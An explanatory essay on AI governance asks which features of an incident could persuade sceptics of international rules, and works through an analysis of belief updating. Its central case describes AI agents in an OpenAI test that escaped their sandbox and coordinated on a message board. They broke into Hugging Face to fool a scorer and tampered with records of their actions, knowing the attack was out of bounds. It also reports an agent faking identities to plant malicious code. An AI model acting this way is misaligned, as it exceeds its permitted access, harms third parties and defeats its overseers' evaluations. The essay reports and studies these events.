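# Which Features of an AI Incident Could Make Opponents in the AI Governance Debate Agree

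## What the two sides dispute and what agreement would mean

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, standards and company practices meant to control how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Most of it is national or regional. One of the field's main disputes is whether states should also accept binding international rules, meaning obligations towards one another that can be checked and enforced. This dispute came before the United Nations in September 2026. On 21 September, twenty countries, including Germany and Canada, called for a global body to oversee AI, while the United States abstained, as Hallas (2026) reported in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI*. The next day, President Donald Trump rejected international regulation in his speech to the General Assembly, according to AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). He would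 leave AI "exactly where it is". In *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, Gold (2026) contrasted this position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. China does not oppose oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

Two months before these speeches, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but the dispute continued. Advocates of binding international rules think that lacking them is more dangerous than having them. Sceptics oppose such rules because they think the danger is overstated, or that the rules would be open to abuse or unenforceable.

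### Incidents and warning shots

An AI incident is an event in which the behaviour or use of an AI system causes harm or breaches someone's systems or rights. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) gives a similar official definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries: an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads "directly or indirectly" to harm. This includes harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD uses the term "AI hazard" for an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not.

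The definition covers breaching systems, which makes it a little wider than the OECD's. It does so because an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself) can break into a stranger's network without damaging anything or injuring anyone, and the owners still have grounds to call the event more than a hazard.

Definitions of this type sort events by what they did to people, so people can still dispute the cause. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also uses a definition it calls "effects-based". Such definitions cover a wide range of events. OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* includes a woman who paid 830,000 euros to fraudsters who used AI-generated images to pose as Brad Pitt, and a man who spent ten days in jail after a faulty face-recognition match. AI did real harm in both cases, but neither gives anyone much reason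 to change their mind about a treaty.

A warning shot is an incident short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of greater danger to come. Catastrophe here means harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or a lasting loss of human control. The disputed danger lies mostly in the future, which is much of the reason people hope incidents will settle the argument. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) expect policymakers who have no concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to dismiss it as science fiction. An incident would give them something concrete to consider. Chernobyl also offers a precedent. After the reactor exploded in 1986 and its fallout crossed Europe, states concluded two binding conventions on nuclear accidents within five months.

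Not all advocates share the hope. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for an international pause in AI development, has often heard people on her own side say that they must hope for warning shots. She replies in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that a disaster works as a warning only for people who already have a picture of the world in which it means something. A commenter on the essay makes a similar point by quoting the writer Gwern, who called a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Gwern was referring to the 2023 episode in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, threatened users. Some people found the episode alarming, while others saw a minor bug that was easy to patch. The same facts about a near miss can support both "that was close" and "nothing bad happened".

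One way around this difficulty is to agree on what an event would mean before it occurs. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has tried this for loss of control, in which operators can no longer restrain an AI system. IST's *An AI Loss of Control "Warning Shot"* (2026) describes five levels of severity meant to help policymakers decide when to step in. The distinction between levels three and four depends on whether people can still reverse what is happening. Such a scale helps only if advocates and sceptics both accept it beforehand, and they start from very different accounts of the risk.

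### The advocates' case

Barnett and Scher (2025), both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, argue the strong form of the case in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. The leading AI companies say they aim to build systems that outperform people at most cognitive work, and Barnett and Scher expect this to happen in the 2020s or 2030s. They think nobody has a robust way to steer such systems, and they conclude that the present course has "an unacceptably high likelihood of leading to human extinction". Besides loss of control, they warn of misuse (for example, to make biological weapons), war between great powers, and the lock-in of a harmful order such as a stable global dictatorship.

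Barnett and Scher propose that states first build an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor dangerous AI development everywhere and stop it on demand. This would be followed later by a Halt, a global moratorium that might last decades. The Off Switch is easier for a doubter to accept than the Halt. They argue that someone who thinks loss of control is unlikely may still want the monitoring, because it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability.

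They also grade the risks of the alternatives. A world of light national regulation, much like today's, gets "high" for loss of control and misuse, and "mid" for war and lock-in. The Off Switch and Halt get "low" for everything except lock-in, which is again "mid". These grades are judgements, but the "mid" for lock-in is still a notable concession from two advocates, because some sceptics fear a body with the power to stop AI development everywhere.

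Other advocates ask for less, or reach a similar position for different reasons. The kind of oversight body that the twenty countries want is much milder than a moratorium. Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States races China to superintelligence, China could win, the race could lead to war, or nobody could end up in control of the result. They see no sign so far that China is set on such a race, and they want Washington to work on safety both alone and with others.

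### Why sceptics object

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers and was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, thinks the danger is overstated. "I think this is becoming a panic," he says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. People who think this way tend to judge rules by the benefits they would prevent. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, rejected a global governance framework in June 2026, arguing that governments should see opportunity first and "should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", as IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports.

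Another worry is that somebody will abuse the rules. Sacks suspects the companies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called on firms to slow down and asked the US government for an exemption from antitrust law so that they could discuss how. Sacks told them to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that they needed the law suspended "so you can form a cartel", according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He was objecting to a domestic exemption and an approval process, not a treaty, but the suspicion could easily extend to one, because large firms can live with rules that keep small ones out. Others suspect a rival state. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, describe Chinese diplomats as on an "AI governance" offensive at the UN. Someone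 who sees the UN talks that way will read a proposal for global rules as part of a contest between states.

The objection that rules are unenforceable against rivals assumes that AI is a race with one winner. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump expressing this view in September 2026: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If the prize is that large, every signatory to a treaty has a reason to cheat and to expect others to cheat, though Trump did not go on to say that a treaty would fail.

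*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) formally models the incentive to deploy first, and its result applies directly to warning shots. If an accident convinces every player that an AI disaster would be worse than they had thought, the incentive remains almost as strong in a race where the loser gets next to nothing, because holding back gives up the gains from winning without stopping the rival. A player who rates its own odds above its rival's will even speed up. In the model, an accident changes this only if it is severe enough that governments change the payoffs themselves, for instance by imposing liability or sharing out the winner's gains. An advocate can take that as an argument for rules, though a sceptic will ask who would impose them on Beijing or Washington.

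### Five levels of agreement

Since the sceptics have such different reasons, "agreeing about an incident" can mean several things. It helps to separate five claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. The event happened as reported.
2. AI caused it.
3. It shows a general danger and not one firm's mistake.
4. National law and liability cannot contain that danger.
5. Binding international rules are better than none.

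The levels measure how many of the five claims an incident leads a person to accept, which may differ from how many the person believes. Barnett and Scher, for example, held the fifth claim in 2025 on general grounds. But anyone who argues from an incident to a treaty has to establish all five claims, and an opponent can reject any of them.

In an invented example, a Danish shipping firm lets an AI agent from an American developer manage its port bookings. A manager tells the agent to clear a backlog. The agent finds a password for a German port's booking system and cancels the slots of forty other firms. Medicine spoils on the quay, and the losses come to 30 million euros. Two officials, Marta and Jonas, read the investigators' findings. Both accept the logs and agree that the agent, not an employee, made the cancellations. Jonas blames the firm because it had switched off the step at which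 a person approves changes, but Marta thinks that any capable agent will sooner or later use a forbidden method if it is the quickest.

The next spring, another developer's agent does much the same thing at a firm with every safeguard switched on. Jonas now grants the third claim, but adds that courts can make such firms pay, and that this will make them careful. Marta answers that the developer is outside both countries' jurisdiction, and that the German port had no say in what the Danish firm ran. Even if Jonas concedes this too, he can still reject a treaty because the next agent's country of origin might sign it and cheat. Each piece of evidence has changed his views, but he opposes a treaty as firmly as he did at the start.

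Sacks stops agreeing at roughly the same point as Jonas did after the second incident. He does not deny that AI products can do harm, but he thinks product liability and market pressure already discipline the companies and an approval regime would add nothing. He has endorsed the view of Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, that companies which release unsafe technology may face civil and even criminal cases. He would also accept standards for transparency and audits if the auditors were truly independent, according to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Bloomberg report. More proof that AI can go wrong would therefore do little to persuade him. An advocate would need an incident whose harm liability could not have prevented or repaired.

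People can also disagree at a much lower level. Elmore imagines an AI system that runs the machines in intensive care units and kills several thousand patients because it calculates that their deaths would minimize costs and suffering. The news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a bad firmware update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public believes some other explanation, and some of the rest are debating end-of-life care. Elmore invented the case to make a point, so it isn't evidence of how often this would happen, but it does show that thousands of deaths may not be enough to move people past the second level.

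### Six features that would matter

The power cut, the firmware update and Jonas's careless firm are all alternative explanations, meaning accounts of an incident that let a person keep their prior view of AI danger. An incident would be hard to explain away if its features ruled out such accounts. Several writers have published lists of what a successful warning shot would need, and some of those lists include the political climate. The six features below are all properties of the incident or of the inquiry into it.

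- Clear attribution means that investigators can establish that an AI system, and which one, carried out the harmful acts; it bears on levels one and two.
- Independent verification is confirmation by people whom the responsible party neither chose, paid nor limited, and it bears on the same two levels.
- A large counterfactual contribution means that much of the harm, or of its probability, would have been absent without AI, which bears on level three.
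- Spontaneous origin, which also bears on level three, means that the harmful behaviour arose without anyone arranging conditions to produce it.
- Damage across borders bears on level four, because a country can suffer harm from a system that its own law does not reach.
- Severity is the size of the harm in deaths, injuries, money or lost services; it belongs to no single level, but it raises the stakes of being wrong at every one of them.

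None of the six bears directly on level five. An incident can show that an AI system did harm that no national court could reach. But someone could know everything about the incident and still not know whether a rival would keep to a treaty or an oversight body would stay within its powers, because those questions depend on facts about governments.

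## The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models

Before OpenAI releases a model, it tests how well the model can attack computer systems. In one test, ExploitGym, an AI agent receives a piece of software and a known weakness in it. The agent has to break in through that weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. To learn the most a model could do, OpenAI runs the test without the filters that stop its public products from helping hackers. It keeps every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no open route to the internet. In July 2026, hundreds of agents taking this test broke into Hugging Face.

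OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a timeline of the events. The agents ran on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a more restricted form. The other, which did most of the agents' work, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

### The weeks before

The sandboxes' weak point was an internal store from which OpenAI let agents fetch extra software, using a login they all shared. On 12 May, during training, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in the store asking any agent that had the file to upload it. A day later, other agents had found such notes and were writing their own. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the store to get onto the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

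In late June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders found that the agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the store. OpenAI took it offline, fixed the vulnerabilities it had found and resumed the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders had not yet understood what the messages meant. The company concedes that some of these signals could have led it to act sooner.

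### The intrusion, 8 to 13 July

On 8 July agents found that they could also leave messages in folder names. The next day one of them escaped its sandbox and reached the internet through another flaw in the store. Nobody had known about the flaw. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board.

On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal confidential data when they processed it. Other agents copied the method, and later that day they were running their own commands on the servers. They took less than 13 hours to get from a single machine to administrator rights over whole groups of machines. By 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off, they had run code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also used exposed logins to get into four accounts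 on other companies' services.

### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It said that an autonomous system of AI agents had driven the attack "end to end", and that it had informed law enforcement. It did not know whose model the attacker had used, but considered both a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed and a freely downloadable one that had none. Both possibilities assumed a human attacker, and for five days people could take the incident for a crime committed by a person using AI. Early press coverage fitted that view. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published on 20 July, treated the breach as a sign that hacking was moving from AI-assisted to AI-led.

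Hugging Face also reported that its staff had trouble using AI models to analyse the record of the attack, which had more than 17,000 entries. The commercial models they tried first refused because the material looked like hacking, so they turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, agents set off an alarm at OpenAI while breaking further into the company's own systems. Staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and had come across the name of OpenAI's software store while investigating. On 21 July OpenAI announced that a combination of its own models, running with what it called "reduced cyber refusals",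 had carried out the attack (Hendrix, 2026, *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*).

### What the agents were after

On 22 July, Fortune (2026) reported the first explanation, that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. This made the incident look like ordinary cheating on a very large scale. Five weeks later, two investigators from METR (a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour) and one from Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation) gave a different account. They had spent six days at OpenAI, under terms agreed with the company, reading the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and wrote while reasoning.

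METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the message board. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

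Many of the agents had received impossible tasks by mistake, because the weakness they had to use did not allow a break-in. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags and could calculate the flag for any task. However, from reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that the scoring program would check their records and reject any flag not obtained in the intended way. So they looked for a way to fool the scorer. Some tried to swap the target software for an easier version, and others tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, with some success. This led to the attack on Hugging Face, where agents hoped to find traces of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked.

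Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face to avoid failing a check that OpenAI had never switched on. As far as METR could tell, the calculated flags would have passed without the break-in.

One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often delegated parts of the work. Agents with little time left on their own tasks volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that the others could learn something. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unethical and outside their task. Their stated reasons for joining anyway were that the research would be useful to the board and that they were inclined to help their peers.

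METR's counts are estimates because its three investigators had to use AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. The main findings surprised them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026).

### People who took it as a warning

By 24 July many people were calling the incident a warning shot, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. OpenAI called it "unprecedented", and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company saw it as "an important moment for AI safety". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that models were becoming so capable that companies struggled to measure everything they could do, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Brockman's explanation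 would make the incident evidence of a general danger, the third of the five levels of agreement. It also suits OpenAI, because a problem shared by the whole industry is less embarrassing than a faulty sandbox.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further. He told the Associated Press that people had to take the incident as a warning shot "to not make them smarter", and that this would probably require global collaboration. ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) carried the remark on 23 July. The remark goes from the event to something like the fifth level in a single sentence, but Soares had held that view for years, and his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in 2025.

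After the investigation, Cotra wrote that she considered the attack a major warning shot. She thought it might be the last clear one, because these agents had tried to fool an automated scorer and later ones might try to fool people. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like this one could be capable of taking over the entire internet. He gave the attack as one of his reasons for wanting slower development.

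Some of those who expected more trouble were skeptical of the AI companies' claims about their products. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist best known for arguing that language models are less capable than their makers believe, wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that nobody had a clear plan for all the risks and that more incidents of this type would follow. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in Fortune that the hack had been only a matter of time and had exposed a huge blind spot in AI policy.

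### Where other readers stop agreeing

A few people rejected even the first level, that the event happened as reported. When the journalist Casey Newton posted about the incident on Bluesky, one user replied that it was basically a marketing pitch. Newton answered in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* that OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for days and given the police a case. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, made a more careful version of the marketing point to the Associated Press. He did not dispute the facts, but observed that OpenAI needed to raise money and that investors take "dangerous" to mean "powerful".

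The order of events is the best evidence against a stunt. Hugging Face reported an attack by AI agents and called in the police before OpenAI said anything. The two companies then compared their separate investigations and found the same stolen credentials in both. Hugging Face profits when people prefer openly available models, but that interest would better explain how it told the story than why it would invent a break-in.

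Hardly anyone disputes the second level if it means only that AI agents carried out the acts. The disagreement is over the word "rogue", which implies that the agents defied their instructions. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security firm Luta Security, wrote that the model was "doing exactly what it was told, in ways nobody anticipated". The cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley told Live Science that the failure lay with the people who designed the test, relaxed its controls and underestimated the model. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the policy analyst Samuel Hammond reserves the term "rogue AI" for a system that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. Under that definition, the July agents misbehaved but were not rogue.

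METR's findings support part of this criticism. The agents were trying to get good scores on a test that people had given them, and the investigators saw no plan to harm anyone. But "exactly what it was told" is an overstatement. The test required a particular method, and the agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds before they joined it. If an employee robbed a supplier to meet a sales target, few people would say that the employer had ordered the robbery.

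Most of the critics stop agreeing at the third level, which is whether the incident shows a general danger or one firm's mistake. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, argued that these test systems are meant to get round internet restrictions and hack servers, that there was no rogue agent, and that "the real issue here was OpenAI's sloppiness". On 25 October, Higgins (2026) argued in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents and that panicked commentators had uncritically accepted an industry story about how powerful the agents were. Bolt (2026) gave the same reading in *New Report Alleges That OpenAI’s Rogue-AI Attack Was Actually a Human Failure*, published on 18 September by Townhall, a conservative American news site.

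OpenAI's own chronology gives considerable support to those who blame the firm. Staff saw agents on the internet in May, and in June they let a test continue after an alert. They restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over the store.

Though carelessness explains how the agents got out, it doesn't explain much about why so many of them attacked a third party once they could. Newton similarly writes that companies can be responsible for their models without fully controlling them. The UK government's AI Security Institute also reported that an agent in its own tests had invented human identities to slip malicious code into a public software project, which makes it harder to blame the problem on one firm. Glyn Moody, who described that case in Techdirt, agrees with the critics that "rogue" is misleading but still finds the incidents worrying.

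The security expert Thomas Ptacek tried to play down the story in a different way. He said, in a remark that Willison (2026) reposted on 22 July, that a freely downloadable model from 2025, with suitable software around it, could do this kind of escape and break into most networks. He thought the episode was surprising only to people who had assumed that OpenAI built sounder sandboxes. If he is right, the research model's abilities were not unusual, but the danger is also much less specific to OpenAI, because anyone can run such a model. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly finds the agents' methods old and only their speed and autonomy new.

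Buck Shlegeris, the head of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, objected to colleagues in the field who said the incident proved that current alignment methods (training models to behave as their makers intend) do not work. He suspected that OpenAI had not applied such training to some of the models involved. If so, the incident is weak evidence about models that have had it, although Shlegeris wasn't sure the training would have helped.

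At the fourth level, the question is whether national law can contain the danger. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) treats the incident as a matter for American investigators. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states have opened inquiries. Nguyen and colleagues fear that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and overlook managers' decisions will end up supplying OpenAI's defence. Their argument is compatible with a treaty but doesn't depend on one.

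### "Panic" and "hoax"

Neither of the two best-known dismissals from Trump's circle was a judgment on the intrusion. CBS News presented David Sacks's September remark about a panic as referring to general fears that AI could harm people. He had used almost the same words before the intrusion. In Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, he compared the alarm to a "moral panic" and said that there was very little evidence of imminent catastrophe but that he was open to evidence.

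In the same interview he acknowledged that some leading models raised serious cybersecurity concerns, and described one of Anthropic's as being at the level of a cyber weapon. The July incident probably had less effect on him because he already thought of a model as a weapon and so was less likely to be surprised when one broke into a server.

*I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested in September that the backlash against AI was a coordinated "psyop" linked to the election season and to the threat from open-source AI. This was an accusation against the people raising the alarm, and Sacks could make it without denying that the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

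Trump used a stronger word, writing on 14 September that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) shows that he was answering Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who had asked for more government oversight. His posts relate to the intrusion only indirectly, because Amodei had cited it. If the posts are read as a general position, Trump rejects the third level, because he denies the danger that the incident might illustrate. He rejects the fifth level separately, arguing that only China would gain if America restrained itself. Evidence about the agents could in principle answer the first objection, but it is irrelevant to the second.

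### Who changed their mind

Altman is the clearest case of a public figure who says the incident moved him. In an interview soon afterwards, he called it the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", said that OpenAI had paused training because of it, and added that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". In September he supported Amodei's call for a slower pace and said that companies would need their government's help with international coordination. OpenAI did stop at least some training. According to its technical report, it halted all training of the research model, and of models derived from it, on 25 July.

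Scott Alexander collected such reactions in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He was puzzled by Altman's reaction, because Altman knew the literature on AI risk and should have expected an incident like this. Alexander allows that Altman may have been pretending to be concerned, and that OpenAI might have had other reasons to stop training. Still, he thinks a company is unlikely to invent an incident that made it interrupt its own work.

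More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies also signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace AI development. Many had probably been worried before the incident. Their signatures made it easier for others in the industry to say the same, regardless of what they had learned from the incident.

As Alexander understands him, the economist Tyler Cowen found the incident reassuring because an AI system had finally attacked somebody and the results were not so bad. Alexander compares this to judging a forecast hurricane by the light rain from its outermost cloud. The rain confirms that the storm is real but gives no reason to expect the rest to be mild. He thinks the incident settled whether AI agents would ever attack a company unprompted, but that estimates of how much harm such attacks can do should come from existing knowledge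 of hacking and from the steady improvement of the models.

The comparison works because everyone knows how hurricanes develop, but Cowen and Alexander disagree about whether later cases involving AI agents will be worse than the first. Someone who expected the first real attack to be a disaster has learned something from this mild one, while someone who always expected a gradual increase has learned almost nothing about what comes next.

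## How an incident is explained away, in numbers

Bayes' rule, from probability theory, describes how far a piece of evidence should move people who, like Cowen and Alexander, started with different expectations. We can use it to calculate how much an alternative explanation weakens an incident as evidence.

### Odds and the likelihood ratio

The rule is easiest to use with odds. Someone who gives a claim a probability of 5% thinks it 19 times as likely to be false as true, so the odds are 1 to 19. Bayes' rule, in the odds form that Jern, Chang and Kemp use in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014), is then a single multiplication:

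new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises a person's belief in the claim, and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If the ratio is 1, the person's belief should not change, however shocking the evidence is.

The third of the five levels of agreement is the claim that an incident shows a general danger and not one firm's mistake. Suppose a sceptic gives this claim a probability of 5% before reading a published report of the incident, and would count as persuaded at 80%. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are illustrations.) Moving from 5% to 80% means going from odds of 1 to 19 to odds of 4 to 1, which requires a likelihood ratio of 4 × 19 = 76. Even if the report was certain to appear in a world with the general danger, its probability in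 a world without that danger would have to be 1.3% or less.

### One surviving explanation

A report of an incident can appear even if the danger isn't real, because something else may have caused it. A human hacker may have been steering the agents, the company may have exaggerated, or one careless firm may have set up its test badly. Suppose the sceptic thinks that such causes would together produce the same report 25% of the time if the claim is false. The report can be at most 100% likely if the claim is true, so the likelihood ratio is at most 100/25, or 4. The sceptic's odds therefore rise from 1:19 to at most 4:19, which is an increase in probability from 5% to about 17%.

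Investigators now rule out all but one of the explanations, leaving one with a probability of 5%. The cap on the ratio rises to 20, and the sceptic's probability rises to about 51%.

| Probability of the report if there is no general danger | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest belief a 5% sceptic can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4 | 17% |
| 20% | 5 | 21% |
| 10% | 10 | 34% |
| 5% | 20 | 51% |
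| 1.3% | 76 | 80% |

Ruling out alternative explanations moves the sceptic most near the end. Removing the first five percentage points of alternative explanation moves the sceptic from 17% to 21%, while removing most of the last five moves them from 51% to 80%. A sceptic who has reasoned correctly may still be at even odds after an advocate has ruled out four explanations out of five, even though the advocate may feel that the argument is nearly over. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* treats as central to this kind of reasoning the idea that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, so a single remaining competitor limits how much the incident can persuade the sceptic.

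The table also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because its ratios hold only if the report was certain to appear in a dangerous world. If such an incident had only a 50% chance of happening in that world, every ratio would halve, and the sceptic in the top row would end up just below 10%.

The physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed an extreme case in *Mrs Stewart’s telepathic powers*, a section of his textbook *Probability Theory* (2003). In a reported telepathy experiment, Gloria Stewart guessed cards, with a one in five chance of being right each time. She was right 9,410 times in 37,100 attempts, almost 2,000 more than expected by chance. If luck and telepathy were the only explanations, anyone who had not already thought telepathy extremely improbable would now have to give it a probability with more than a hundred nines after the decimal point.

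The score did not persuade Jaynes that Mrs Stewart was telepathic. The experimenters might have kept poor records, left out her bad days or invented the whole thing, or she might have been playing a trick with a small mirror. Each of these would explain the score about as well as telepathy, and Jaynes thought each was more plausible to begin with. Another 37,000 guesses would not have persuaded him, because the same explanations would have covered those too.

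Some people expect a series of smaller AI incidents to persuade sceptics when a single one cannot. Two incidents with a likelihood ratio of 4 each give a combined ratio of 16, enough to move the sceptic from 5% to 46%, but only if their alternative explanations are independent. A sceptic who thinks AI companies generally profit from sounding dangerous can explain both incidents the same way, so the second report adds little.

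### When confirming one cause weakens another

Investigators usually confirm or exclude explanations one at a time, and each finding changes the probability of the others. Researchers call it explaining away when evidence for one cause makes another less probable. *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning* (Henrion and Druzdzel, 2013) illustrates this with a man named Harry who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may be getting a cold or be allergic to a cat he hasn't seen.

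In their figures, a cold and an allergy attack each have a probability of 8% before Harry sneezes. The sneezing raises the probability of a cold to about 52%. If Harry then learns for certain that he is having an allergy attack, the probability of a cold falls back to about 9%. He has learned nothing directly about whether he has a cold, but the allergy attack is enough to explain the sneezing.

Excluding a cause has the opposite effect, which Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, call augmentation. If Harry is sneezing but has no allergy, and only colds and allergies make people sneeze, he must have a cold. Henrion and Druzdzel use the term "leak" for the probability that an effect occurs without any of the listed causes. If sneezing has a leak of 10%, excluding the allergy no longer makes a cold certain, but leaves its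 probability at about 44%. For an AI incident, the leak covers explanations that nobody has thought of yet, and no list of features can remove it completely.

Explaining away also requires that each cause could have produced the effect alone. The holes in OpenAI's sandbox do not meet this condition, because they let the agents out but did not make them attack anyone. If an attack requires both an opening and agents ready to use it, finding the opening does not make it less probable that the agents were ready.

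Some causes also tend to occur together. In an example from Cruz and colleagues, several kinds of mosquito carry an invented disease. If two kinds rarely bite but nearly always bite together, finding a bite from one can make a bite from the other more probable. Carelessness and dangerous models might be linked in this way if competition between companies encourages both. A sceptic would reasonably want evidence of that link before accepting that a firm's negligence makes a general danger more probable.

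### Blaming a background assumption

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment always tests a hypothesis together with the physicist's other assumptions. When the prediction fails, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". The American philosopher W. V. Quine extended the argument to all beliefs about the world, and philosophers now call it the Duhem–Quine thesis. A sceptic confronted with an incident can always keep the main belief, that there is no general danger, and give up a background assumption, such as that the firm took ordinary care or that its account is accurate.

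Probability theory allows a sceptic to explain away an incident, but it determines how much confidence the sceptic must give up. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) works through a simple case in which an observation is impossible if the main belief and the background assumptions are both true, and certain otherwise. Suppose a sceptic was 95% sure of the main belief, that there was no general danger, and, independently, 75% sure of the background assumptions. Because the sceptic was less sure of the background assumptions, the incident lowers confidence in them to 13%, but lowers confidence in the main belief only to 83%.

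This is the earlier calculation, applied to the belief that there is no danger. The sceptic's 25% doubt about the background assumptions is the 25% chance of getting the report without the danger, and an 83% belief that there is no danger leaves 17% for the claim that there is. If the sceptic had been 99% sure of the background assumptions beforehand, the same incident would have cut the main belief from 95% to 16%. So whether people can plausibly blame a background assumption after an incident depends a good deal on whether they already had good reason to doubt it.

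Gershman stresses that this reasoning doesn't require bias. People do also read evidence in ways that suit them, but someone who didn't would get the same numbers.

Blaming the background is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, the astronomers Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 observers found Neptune. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, with a planet he called Vulcan. But Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit. The two explanations looked alike, and astronomers could tell which was right only because each predicted where a planet would be. "It was one careless firm" can be checked in a similar way, since it implies that agents at careful firms will not do the same thing.

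### Two readers of one report

Suppose Ines and Paul both think there is a 5% chance that the general danger is real. They also agree that a serious attack by AI agents within five years has a 50% chance if the danger is real and a 2.5% chance if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 20. Then an AI company announces that its agents have carried out such an attack.

Ines believes the company would announce an attack if, and only if, one had happened, so the announcement raises her probability that the danger is real to 51%. Paul suspects that the company wants to impress investors with how powerful its models are, and he thinks there is a 40% chance it would announce an attack even if none had happened. He therefore puts the probability of the announcement at 70% if the danger is real and 41.5% if it is not. The ratio of the two is about 1.7, which raises his probability that the danger is real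 from 5% to 8%. If he thought the company would publish the story whatever happened, the ratio would be exactly 1 and he would stay at 5%.

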